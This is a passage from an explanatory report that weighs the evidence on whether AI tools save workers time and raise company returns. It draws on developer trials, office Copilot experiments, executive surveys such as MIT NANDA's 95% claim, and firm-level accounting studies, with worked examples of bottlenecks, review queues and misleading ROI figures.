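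The newer results point towards a saving, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks they probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that would gain most from AI were the most likely to be missing. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Others declined to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put some off. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

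Microsoft has larger and newer data on coding agents. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, while the company rolled out Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The study counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the team has accepted. Engineers who were using an agent in the first full week of January merged an estimated 24% more than they would have without one, based on the records of colleagues who never used one. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be chance.

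This was not a randomised trial, and people who chose to use agents early may have been about to speed up anyway. The researchers tested for this by treating October 2025 as the rollout date, and found no gain from then. The test cannot rule out that adopters were busier than usual in the spring. On the other hand, engineers at Microsoft already had an AI assistant in their code editors, so the 24% gain is on top of any gain from the older tools.

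The number of merged pull requests also rises if engineers split their work into smaller pieces, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure the work's value. All three work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Even so, a gain of this size that lasts four months is good evidence that coding agents now save time for the people who take to them.

### Office work

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the 7,137 workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, the same assistant that the UK departments tested. Workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average, or about 3% of a 40-hour week, and regular use cut it by 3.6 hours. Weaker evidence suggested that regular users finished documents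 5% to 25% faster.

Overall, time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at just as many. Automatic notes may make meetings more useful, which could lead people to hold more of them. Workers with Copilot answered as many emails as their colleagues, and slightly sooner, so they weren't saving time by ignoring messages. Dillon and colleagues conclude that people changed the habits they could change alone, but not those that needed their colleagues to change too.

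Average AI use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a person's employer predicted their use better than their industry or previous work habits did. The researchers could not see the content of anyone's work, so they don't know what people did with the hours they saved.

### Pay, hours and new tasks

In Denmark, researchers can link survey answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They worked in 11 occupations that suit AI chatbots, including accounting, software development and teaching. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour a week.

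Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' earnings and recorded hours had not changed relative to those of similar workers. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. Daily users and people who said they saved more than an hour a day also saw no relative change in earnings. Users earned 4% to 9% more than other workers, but they already did before chatbots arrived. This is a selection effect, which would look like a return on AI in a comparison that used only 2024 data.

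Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut their staff or wage bills relative to others, so the time saved did not lower employers' labour costs. Very little of it led to higher pay for staff. If these firms gained, it must have been through more output or better work. The Danish study can't show whether output or quality rose, because its data on firms' revenue ended in 2022.

Workers say they put the saved time back into their jobs. In the survey, 85% of users said they moved at least some of it to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task that AI had shortened, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. People may be reluctant to admit to taking breaks, though. Saved time can also be lost without anyone taking a break. If AI saves an employee three minutes on each of eight emails, the 24 minutes come in pieces too short for another project, and the rest of the day's work may expand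 to fill them.

Some of the saved time goes to new tasks related to AI. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described involved checking the quality of AI output or complying with rules on its use, and about 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace.

Researchers know less about the rest of Europe. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Generative AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say that it had created new ones. But people in jobs that are already changing may be more likely to try AI. Henseke therefore predicted AI use from how well each occupation suits AI and how common AI use is in each country, compared the predictions with reported changes in tasks, and found no detectable effect.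 The estimates are imprecise. Most interviews took place in the first half of 2024, so the result applies to early chatbot use and not to agents.

### The bottleneck formula

A large saving on one step may hardly shorten the whole process. If AI makes a share s of a process g times faster, the whole process becomes this many times faster:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to deliver a new software feature, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing it. If AI doubles the speed of coding alone, delivery becomes 18% faster, since 1 / (0.7 + 0.15) = 1.18. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. The blogger Dubach (2026) puts coding at 25% to 35% of software development, which would give a gain of 14% to 21%.

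| Share of the process that AI speeds up | That share 2× faster | 10× faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05× | 1.10× | 1.11× |
| 30% | 1.18× | 1.37× | 1.43× |
| 60% | 1.43× | 2.17× | 2.50× |
| 90% | 1.82× | 5.26× | 10× |

Better AI helps little if it only makes the same step faster. If coding is 30% of the process, doubling its speed makes the whole process 18% faster, and even instant coding makes it only 43% faster. Doubling the speed of 90% of the process makes it 82% faster. Coding agents may therefore be worth more for the testing and debugging they take on than for writing code faster.

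In Alibaba's support chats, identifying the problem took 36 seconds of an average 466-second chat, so even an instant diagnosis would have shortened chats by only about 8%. The AI assistant cut the time for that step by 27.6%, which alone would have shortened chats by about 2%. Chats became 4.1% shorter because agents who used the assistant also replied faster later in the conversation.

The formula assumes that the other steps take as long as before, which is often untrue. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours, including 30 for coding and 20 for review, and AI cuts coding by 15 hours. If reviewers need 10 more hours because there is more code and nobody on the team wrote it by hand, the feature takes 95 hours. If they need more than 15 extra hours, the feature takes longer than it did without AI.

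Something like this seems to be happening in software teams. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, cites records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown by percentages several times larger than the gains in output. A large percentage increase in a short review can still be only a few minutes, and the records don't come from an experiment. The increases are still worrying, because bugs and incidents create work for other people.

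When AI adds to reviewers' work, delays can grow much faster than the workload. Suppose a senior engineer can review 10 changes a week and 8 arrive. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review times vary at random, a change takes on average 1/(10 − 8) = half a week from submission to approval. If AI raises arrivals by 20%, to 9.6 a week, it takes 1/(10 − 9.6) = 2.5 weeks. At 10 arrivals or more, the backlog keeps growing. Every programmer could correctly report being 20% more productive while customers waited longer for each feature. A firm can avoid this by moving people to the slow step or changing how that step works. Microsoft's reviewers seem to have kept up, since the study there counted only pull requests merged within 28 days.

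### Checking, correcting and unwanted work

Checking and redoing AI output can use up the time saved before the worker passes the work on. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, or 20 minutes to give to an AI and check. If the result is unusable, the worker then has to do the task by hand. With a failure rate of p, the average time is 20 + 60p minutes. At a failure rate of 10%, the average is 26 minutes, less than half the time by hand. At 56%, roughly the share of suggestions that the METR developers rejected in early 2025, the average is about 54 minutes. At that failure rate, if checking took ten minutes longer, the worker would be faster without AI.

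A worker who skips the checking still reports a saving, but someone else may lose time as a result. Suppose a manager uses AI to write a long report in one hour instead of three, and six colleagues each need an extra 25 minutes to understand and correct it. The colleagues together lose two and a half hours, which is more than the two hours the manager saved. People have started to call such output "workslop". In the Danish survey, about 4% of workers who had never used a chatbot said that AI had given them new work. The figure was 10% among teachers, whose new work was mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

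Problems can also appear months later. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a study in which open-source projects that adopted Cursor produced code faster for the first two months, but the complexity of the code and the number of automatic warnings about it kept rising. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. Later repairs would be harder if the person responsible no longer knew how the code worked.

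Some output needs no correction but isn't worth producing. AI makes it easy to add a dashboard, a longer appendix or a fifth version of a slide, each of which takes time to read. Dillon and colleagues found no clear rise in the number of documents produced in their trial, but their data end in 2024 and the tools have become much better at producing documents since.

### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

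Developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points, even though they were experts who had just finished the tasks. One reason is that nobody does the same task twice, so people have to guess how long it would have taken without AI. People may also mistake less effort for less time, since waiting for an AI and reading its answer is less tiring than writing. One developer in METR's second experiment compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

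Another cause is that AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher spends 34 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, at her usual speed, and 6 hours using AI to build dashboards that would have taken 60 hours by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 94 hours, so she can honestly say that AI made her 2.35 times faster. But she would never have spent 60 hours on dashboards. If they are worth as much to her team as 8 hours of her usual work, AI has raised the value of her week by 5%.

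METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times faster. Across three questions about the value of their work, the median reported gain ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Even these answers may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The sample may not be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

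Self-reports are sometimes closer to measured savings. Staff in the UK's Copilot trials reported savings equivalent to 1.6 to 2.2 hours a week, and the trial at 66 firms measured 1.3 hours on email alone. People may judge small savings on routine tasks better than large ones on complicated projects.

Errors like those of METR's developers are large enough to make a loss look like a success in an ROI calculation. Suppose a firm has 100 developers, each of whom spends 1,000 hours a year on tasks that AI could help with, at $80 an hour. AI tools and training cost $2,000 per developer, or $200,000 in total. The table applies the figures from METR's two experiments and values every hour saved or lost at $80.

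| Source of the estimate | Change in task time | Value of time saved | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers believed, early 2025 | −20% | $1,600,000 | +700% |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | −$1,520,000 | −860% |
| Measured, returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | $1,440,000 | +620% |
| Measured, new recruits, late 2025 | −4% | $320,000 | +60% |

With late-2025 tools, the belief may have become roughly true for some developers. A firm that relied on it in early 2025 would have been right to expect an eventual gain but badly wrong about the first year. If the firm turns only a quarter of the saved hours into money, the 4% figure for new recruits gives an ROI of −60%.

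A firm that wants to measure the time saved by comparing teams with and without a tool has to do so while the tool, or a major upgrade to it, is still new. METR had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI, which suggests that staff who are used to a tool will not readily give it up for a comparison.

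## What returns do executives report?

Few firms compare teams in this way, so most published figures on company-wide returns come from asking executives. Their answers conflict. In July 2026 Deloitte Canada reported that 90% of the senior leaders it surveyed had seen AI improve productivity over the previous twelve months. Six months earlier, Yotzov and colleagues had asked nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia whether AI had changed productivity at their firms over three years, and 89% said it had not.

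AI improved between the two surveys, but hardly enough to explain the gap between their results. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in who answered and how the questions defined a benefit.

### Sales per employee

Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as the volume of sales per employee. Executives could choose a rise or fall of more than 5%, a rise or fall of less than 5%, or no effect. The researchers counted changes of more than 5% as 7.5% and smaller ones as 2.5%. On that basis, AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1% a year. The gain averaged about 2.6% among the 11% of firms that reported any effect.

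These options are coarse. An executive who thought AI had added half a per cent may well have ticked "no effect", so the 89% probably includes some firms with small gains.

The same executives expected AI to add an average of 1.4% over the next three years, although 60% still expected no effect. The 12% who expected a gain above 5% account for about 0.9 of the 1.4 points. American executives expected the most (2.3%), and German and Australian executives the least (0.9%).

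Yotzov and colleagues found that these executives' past predictions of their own sales and staffing closely matched what happened a year later. Predicting the effect of AI seems to be harder. In 2025, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but Tinkoff and colleagues found in 2026 that only 14% reported a reduction. The 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern.

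### What finance chiefs perceive and what their figures imply

Baslandze and colleagues surveyed US finance chiefs in the same winter. The executives thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their answers about revenue and staffing implied a gain of 0.6%. The implied gain was about 0.8% in finance and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

The averages reflect gains at a small share of firms. The median firm reported no gain on either measure. On the implied measure, at least three quarters of firms had no gain, and only about one in ten reached 3%. The results are therefore closer to those of the four-country survey than the 1.8% figure suggests.

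Firms had also spent very little on AI. Median AI spending was $2,000 in 2025, and the median firm had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue. That amount would buy only a few subscriptions, which could hardly have changed sales per employee at a firm of that size. Among firms that invested in AI in 2025, the average implied gain was higher, between 0.8% and 1.5% depending on the sector.

The gap between perceived and implied gains could come from better quality, delayed revenue, or staff who worked faster but spent the time they saved on work that brought in no money.

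Rounding could also contribute to the gap, because the finance chiefs chose from bands as well. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.8% and cut its staff by 0.7%, its finance chief would choose "little to no change" for both, implying no gain. But output per worker would have risen by about 1.5%, which falls in the 1% to 5% band and counts as 3%. The researchers found a similar gap when they used the top or bottom of each band instead of the middle, so rounding is probably not the main cause. That test may still miss firms whose revenue and staff changes were both below 1%.

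### Revenue, costs and profit

Revenue, costs and profit are closer than sales per employee to the return investors care about. In January 2026 the accountancy and consulting firm PwC published a survey of 4,454 business leaders. According to the health technology site Telecare Aware, 30% reported higher revenue from AI, 26% lower costs and 56% neither, so 44% reported at least one benefit and 12% reported both. The survey also found that 22% said AI had raised their costs.

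In McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, 37% of its 1,719 respondents said that AI had contributed something to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes). This was about the same as a year earlier, even though the share of organisations scaling AI had risen from 38% to 44%. Only 6% both attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and called its value significant.

But 80% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, and half said it helped them make better decisions. Tinkoff and colleagues think companies have not yet turned these individual gains into profit. People may also overrate their own gains, as the developers in METR's study did. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

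McKinsey's respondents were more positive about single departments than about the whole company. Among those whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, about 41% said it had cut costs there, mostly by 10% or less. In marketing and sales, about 37% reported higher revenue, and more than half of those put the increase at 5% or less.

Savings in one department can be large enough to affect a whole company's profit, so the difference can't be explained by saying they are too small. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million, costs of $90 million and EBIT of $10 million, and $9 million of those costs are for its supply chain. If AI cuts supply chain costs by 5%, the company saves $450,000, or 4.5% of its EBIT. If many departments really saved that much, more than 6% of respondents should have reported a large effect on profit. Some of the savings may have been spent on AI itself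 or passed to customers through lower prices. Some of the reported savings may be guesses that managers never checked against the accounts.

### More optimistic surveys

In a Wharton School survey of about 800 senior decision-makers at large US companies, published in October 2025, 74% reported a positive ROI from generative AI. This is one of the most widely quoted optimistic results, but the survey's co-author Stefano Puntoni sees such answers as reflecting the "vibe".

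PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) reports even higher figures. In June 2026 the research firm surveyed 60 senior technology executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, in financial services, healthcare and media. Between 90% and 100% in each industry rated their ROI over the past year as positive, but only 5% to 10% said they were getting a full return. At least half in each industry put full payback at five to six years.

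These answers are compatible only if "positive ROI" means that some money is coming back. A company that spends $10 million and gets back $2 million a year needs five years to recover its outlay. After the first year its ROI is −80%, yet its executives could truthfully say they were getting a return. Nobody has observed a payback that long, because the survey covered tools released since November 2022, less than four years before it took place. With 60 respondents split among three industries, 5% of an industry's respondents is about one person.

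Deloitte released the newest large survey, *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, on 29 October 2026 under the headline *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning*. Of the 3,500 senior leaders surveyed, 81% said that AI had made decisions and execution faster, but only 28% reported revenue gains, up from 20% in January. The survey covered 25 countries, according to IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026).

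An eight-point rise is too large to be chance in samples of this size, but the two surveys may not be comparable. In January, 84% of companies had not redesigned jobs around AI, but in October, 60% had done so to at least a moderate degree. Companies can't have reorganised that quickly, so Deloitte must have changed the question or the way it counted the answers. It may have done the same for revenue.

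### The 95% claim

The best-known pessimistic figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published in July 2025. The group claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, despite spending $30 billion to $40 billion on it. Journalists and investors often repeated this as "95% of AI pilots fail".

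The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They counted an organisation as a success if it had put a custom or task-specific AI tool into production and users or executives said the tool had a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit.

The popular version of the claim doesn't match the report's own figures. About 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had reached production. So about one in four of those that ran a pilot reached production. Most of the 95% that did not reach production had never run a pilot. Far more organisations, 40%, had put general-purpose chatbots into use.

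The researchers also looked for a return only about six months after the pilot. In Deloitte's *AI ROI*, a 2025 survey of 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East, most respondents said a typical use of AI took two to four years to reach a satisfactory ROI, and only 6% reported payback in under a year. If most AI projects eventually paid off on that schedule, researchers checking after six months would still find that only about 5% had done so.

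Critics, including the Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, also argued that the data did not support the headline. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations in the interviews, it is about three of them. Three successes in a random sample of that size would be consistent with a true rate between 1% and 16%, and people who attend AI conferences are not a random sample. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and its report recommended replacing ordinary tools with agents that learn. The researchers warned that their figures were only directionally accurate, but few people who quoted them repeated the warning.

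Computing's *AI yet to deliver promised profits for most firms, Deloitte finds* cites the MIT research alongside PwC's and Deloitte's results as support for the same conclusion. All three agree that most companies had little profit to show for AI by late 2025. But PwC's 56% are companies that said they had gained nothing, while most of the companies in MIT NANDA's 95% had not tried the kind of tool in question.

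### Why the answers differ

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project NANDA, first half of 2025 | 52 organisations interviewed, 153 leaders surveyed | Is a task-specific AI tool in production with a marked effect? | 5% yes |
| Yotzov and colleagues, Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries | How has AI affected sales per employee over three years? | 89% no effect |
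| Baslandze and colleagues, Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 748 US finance executives | How much did AI raise output per worker in 2025? | 1.8% on average (0.6% implied) |
| PwC, published Jan 2026 | 4,454 business leaders | Has AI raised revenue or cut costs? | 56% neither |
| Deloitte, published Oct 2026 | 3,500 senior leaders | Has AI raised revenue? | 28% yes |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels | Has AI contributed to EBIT? | 37% yes |
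| Wharton School, published Oct 2025 | About 800 decision-makers at large US companies | Is the ROI positive? | 74% yes |
| Deloitte Canada, published July 2026 | Senior leaders in Canada | Has AI improved productivity in the past year? | 90% yes |
| PYMNTS Intelligence, June 2026 | 60 technology executives at very large US companies | Was the ROI positive over the past year? | 90–100% yes |

The share of executives reporting returns probably depends most on how the question is worded. Deloitte's surveys alone have produced figures from 6% to 90%. In its 2025 survey of Europe and the Middle East, 6% of executives had recovered their money within a year, and 15% of those using generative AI reported a significant, measurable ROI, according to AB magazine. In its October 2026 survey, 28% reported more revenue. VentureBeat described an earlier Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies had met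 their own ROI targets, though a company that expected to lose money in the first year could meet its target without making a profit. The 90% figure comes from the question in Canada about any improvement in productivity.

One company could appear on both sides of this table. Suppose the company with $10 million in EBIT uses AI to answer customer calls. It saves $400,000 a year on an outside call centre, pays $300,000 a year in running costs, and spends $300,000 on setup, which it records as a first-year expense. Its staffing and sales do not change.

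| Question after one year | True answer |
|---|---|
| Has AI cut customer service costs? | Yes, by $400,000 before the cost of AI |
| Has AI cut the company's total costs? | No, they rose by $200,000 |
| Has AI raised sales per employee? | No |
| Has AI added to EBIT? | No, it reduced EBIT by 2% |
| Is the ROI positive? | −33% with all costs, +33% with running costs alone |
| When will the project pay back? | After three years |

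The customer service manager, the finance chief and the head of AI would all give truthful but different answers about returns, so if a survey reached only one of them, its result would depend on which one.

Surveys with optimistic results tend to question the people who run AI projects. PYMNTS interviewed the main AI decision-makers at each company, and Deloitte, for its January 2026 edition, surveyed leaders directly involved in their companies' AI initiatives. These respondents know more about the projects than a finance chief does, but they are also judging their own work. The four-country survey and the US finance survey mostly reached chief executives and finance chiefs, who see the accounts but may overlook a useful tool in a single department.

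Some surveys also cover only companies that use AI, but this explains only part of the difference in results. In the four-country survey, 69% of firms used AI and 11% reported an effect on productivity. Even if all the firms reporting an effect used AI, they made up only 16% of users. If they all used language models to generate text, as 41% of firms did, the share would be 27% among firms using them that way.

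Fake respondents are another problem. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of the people answering some paid online surveys of specialised groups were impostors. An impostor posing as a technology executive has no company accounts to consult and will probably choose a plausible answer, such as a "somewhat positive" ROI. The American and British executives in the four-country survey are verified and unpaid, but few of the commercial surveys describe comparable checks.

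Commercial interest can favour reports of either high or low returns. McKinsey, PwC and Deloitte all sell AI advice, yet some of the most discouraging figures come from them. A consultancy can benefit from a finding that most companies use AI without profiting from it, because those companies may decide they need a consultant. This incentive doesn't make the figures wrong, but it affects which ones reach the headlines and how the firms explain them.

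Even executives who answer carefully may not know their returns from AI. AB magazine points out that companies often introduce AI as part of a larger programme, which makes its contribution hard to isolate. In Canada, 88% of leaders were confident that they could measure their ROI, but they mostly relied on productivity gains and cost savings. In Deloitte's October survey, 71% of companies tracked their total bill for running AI models, but only 44% tracked the cost per unit of use. A company that doesn't know what an AI-handled call costs can't tell whether it is cheaper than one handled by a person.

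### What the surveys support together

Most respondents reported no gain when surveys asked about financial results for the whole company. That was true of 56% in PwC's survey and at least three quarters of the US finance chiefs on the implied measure. In McKinsey's survey, 63% did not report any contribution to EBIT. The best estimate for 2025 is that AI had no measurable effect on the typical firm's finances and raised sales per employee by well under 1% on average. Perhaps a tenth to a third of firms gained more, depending on how large a gain has to be to count.

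A gain below 1% can still be a good return when a firm has spent little. The median US firm in the finance survey planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. If a firm with that budget and $46 million in revenue raised its sales by 1% and kept a tenth of the increase as profit, it would earn an extra $46,000, an ROI of about 31%.

It is less clear whether returns grew in 2026. The finance chiefs expected the implied gain to triple, from 0.6% to 1.8%. Deloitte found more companies with revenue gains in October than in January, and BCG reported in September that almost half of companies were getting value from AI. McKinsey's figure did not change. It is the only one of these that compares answers to the same question a year apart, though most respondents differed between the two years. They answered in May and June, before many firms had much experience with agents.

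Most of the executives in these surveys were judging tools from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a lot since. Yotzov and colleagues plan to ask similar executives in the same four countries the same questions twice a year from 2026. This should measure any increase in reported returns more reliably than comparing different consultancies' surveys.

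## Have early adopters outperformed later ones?

Company accounts offer a check on what executives report about AI, because they record sales, staff and profit whether or not anyone credits AI for the results. Most researchers who have compared the accounts of firms that use AI with those of other firms found that the users did somewhat better, at least in recent years. This doesn't show that early adopters outperformed later ones, which few studies have tested directly.

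### Why a plain comparison overstates the return

Firms that adopted AI early were often already larger and more productive. Suppose an industry has 100 strong firms, each with sales of $300,000 per worker, and 100 ordinary firms with $200,000. Sixty of the strong firms and 20 of the ordinary ones adopt AI, which raises their sales per worker by 4%. The average adopter now has sales of $286,000 per worker and the average non-adopter $233,000, a gap of about 23%. If AI had had no effect, the gap would still have been 18%.

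This selection effect shows up clearly in European data. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) linked a yearly European Investment Bank survey of about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the US to company accounts for 2019 to 2024. A firm counted as an adopter if it used big data analytics or AI in at least part of its business. Among firms of similar size and age in the same country, sector and year, adopters had about 16% higher sales per employee. The gap fell to 2.8% once the comparison also allowed for investment, profitability, debt and total assets.

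The smaller figure could be slightly too low. A firm that adopted AI several years ago may have more assets today because of it, and adjusting for assets would then remove part of AI's effect. Even so, most of the 16% had little to do with AI. BCG's comparisons of "future-built" companies with laggards make no such adjustment, so they probably also include a large selection effect.

### Predicting European adoption from US firms

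A firm's accounts don't record everything that makes it strong, such as good managers. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore replaced each European firm's own answer about AI with a prediction based on American firms. They matched it with the five most similar US firms in the same sector and size class, based on investment per employee, whether the firm had issued shares or bonds, whether it innovated, and whether it formally tracked its performance. If most of the five used AI, the European firm counted as an adopter, whether or not it actually used AI. They reasoned that one European firm's good management or luck could not influence American firms' decisions.

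Predicted adopters had 4.1% higher sales per employee, with a plausible range of roughly 0.4% to 7.8%. They employed about as many people as other firms and paid them about 3% more on average. The gain depended on size:

| Employees | Effect on sales per employee |
|---|---|
| 5–9 | −5.9%, could be chance |
| 10–49 | −4.1%, could be chance |
| 50–249 | +4.0%, borderline |
| 250 or more | +7.9% |

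It was also larger at firms that invested more in software, data or training.

Some of the 4.1% gain may again be a selection effect. The researchers matched firms partly on whether they innovated and whether they tracked their performance, but did not allow for either when comparing productivity. A European firm that does both will tend to resemble American AI users, and is probably more productive than its neighbours with or without AI. The researchers attribute the gain to more capital per worker, but they didn't measure this directly, and their estimate already allows for each firm's assets the year before.

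Even so, a 4% difference in productivity is plausible. It is much smaller than the gains in experiments on single tasks, and larger than the 0.3% over three years that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues. It is a difference in level, so it does not mean that adopters' productivity grows 4% faster every year.

### Firms that hired AI specialists

Another way to measure a firm's commitment to AI is to count its AI-skilled staff. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues proposed an earlier measure of this kind, and *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) applies a new version to US public companies, covering skills from machine learning to generative AI and agents.

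Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, a post for the think tank ITIF, reports that companies that increased their share of AI staff faster also had larger productivity gains. If one company's increase was faster than another's by one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ), its sales per worker grew by 6.2 percentage points more between 2018 and 2024, and its total factor productivity by 7.5 points more. That is roughly one extra point a year. The link did not exist in the previous decade. Babina, in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, adds that the gains build up gradually over several years.

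The researchers trace the gains to staff who turn a company's knowledge into lasting systems and processes. Long reports that 58% of AI jobs involve such work, compared with 31% of other jobs. A company that bought every employee a chatbot licence but hired no AI specialists would score zero, so the study covers building AI into a business, which many adopters have not tried, rather than using ordinary office tools.

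According to Long, the result holds under other measures of AI and productivity, and is not explained by acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends or the pandemic. However, managers who expected growth may have hired AI specialists in preparation. Checking past trends cannot rule that out, because those managers would have been acting on their expectations.

In a smaller study, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) examined about 500 large US companies. It was a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, done with Larridin, a company that scores firms' use of AI. Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* reports that the study found no significant link between AI hiring and revenue growth. But companies whose filings described their AI systems and results most specifically had revenue growth 8.0 points higher than the vaguest. The hiring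 result doesn't necessarily conflict with Babina's, since this study looked at a single year's revenue growth and Babina's looked at six years of productivity. The 8.0 points are hard to interpret, because a company whose AI project went well has more results to be specific about.

### Profit margins at large US companies

Higher sales per worker need not mean higher profit. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, looked at profit margins. They had a language model score the passages about AI in the annual reports that 510 large companies filed with US regulators from 2016 to 2025. The scale ran from 1, for no sign that the company currently uses AI, to 5, for AI being core to its strategy and financial performance. In 2022, 5% of companies scored 4 or 5, and by 2025, 10% scored 4 and 11% scored 5.

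The researchers estimated how a company's net profit margin (profit as a share of revenue) changed as its score rose. The first estimate allows for lasting differences between companies and for events that affected all companies in a given year. The second allows for events that affected one sector in a given year, such as a bad year for retailers. The table shows the difference in margin, in percentage points, compared with a score of 1.

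| Score | Outside technology, first estimate | Outside technology, second estimate | Technology, first estimate | Technology, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: exploring | −1.7 | −1.6 | +2.8 | +0.9 |
| 3: in some products or processes | −2.7 | −1.7 | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| 4: in production, with expected financial results | +2.4 | +3.2 | +4.3 | +2.0 |
| 5: core to the business | +12.6 | +15.0 | +5.0 | +2.6 |

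The evidence that partial adoption reduces profit is weak. Outside technology, partial adopters appear to lose money and the deepest adopters to gain a lot, a pattern Yu and colleagues call a J-curve because results worsen before they improve. But only the figures for adoption scores 3 and 5 were statistically significant in the first estimate, and the loss at score 3 was not significant in the second. Partial adopters may also have been in sectors that were having bad years.

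The gain at score 5 remains in the second estimate, but it is too large to accept without question. The median margin in the sample is 11%, so an extra 12.6 points would more than double a typical company's profit, whereas few of McKinsey's respondents reported a large effect on profit.

Other explanations are likelier. Only 19 companies outside technology reached score 5, so one or two could move the average a long way. This happened in the analysis of share prices, where the deepest adopters outside technology seemed to be worth 23% less than expected relative to their assets. The gap shrank to 13% when the researchers left out Align Technology and Paycom, whose business had slowed for other reasons. Margins can also be extreme, and the lowest in the data is −854%.

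The scoring is also a problem, because the definition of a 5 mentions financial performance. A company that credits AI for a good year will score higher than one that uses the same systems and has had a poor year. Scores also depend on what companies choose to write. The restaurant chain Chipotle scored 4 in 2018 and 1 in every year from 2020 to 2024. Apple scored 1 throughout, although its phones have had a voice assistant since 2011.

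The deepest adopters had no higher revenue per employee than when they scored 1. If AI had doubled their profits by saving labour, revenue per employee should have risen. Their workforces were about 20% larger, which suggests many of these companies were expanding for reasons other than AI. Yu and colleagues say their results do not estimate what AI caused.

### A 428-basis-point loss at US banks?

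*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) reaches a much more negative conclusion about banks, starting from a sample of 809 US banking groups between 2018 and 2025. In one analysis, AI adopters had a return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) 0.42 percentage points higher than other banks. In a second, meant to isolate the effect of adoption itself, adopting generative AI lowered return on equity by 4.28 percentage points. Kikuchi's explanation is that strong banks adopt first, and adoption then sharply reduces their returns.

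The second method compares adopters with a mix of other banks, weighted so that its results closely matched the adopters' before 2023. The difference after that is the estimated effect. This approach is reasonable with enough banks, but Kikuchi dropped those with incomplete data, which left 10 adopters and 36 others. The separate estimate for large banks, a loss of 129 basis points, is based on four adopters.

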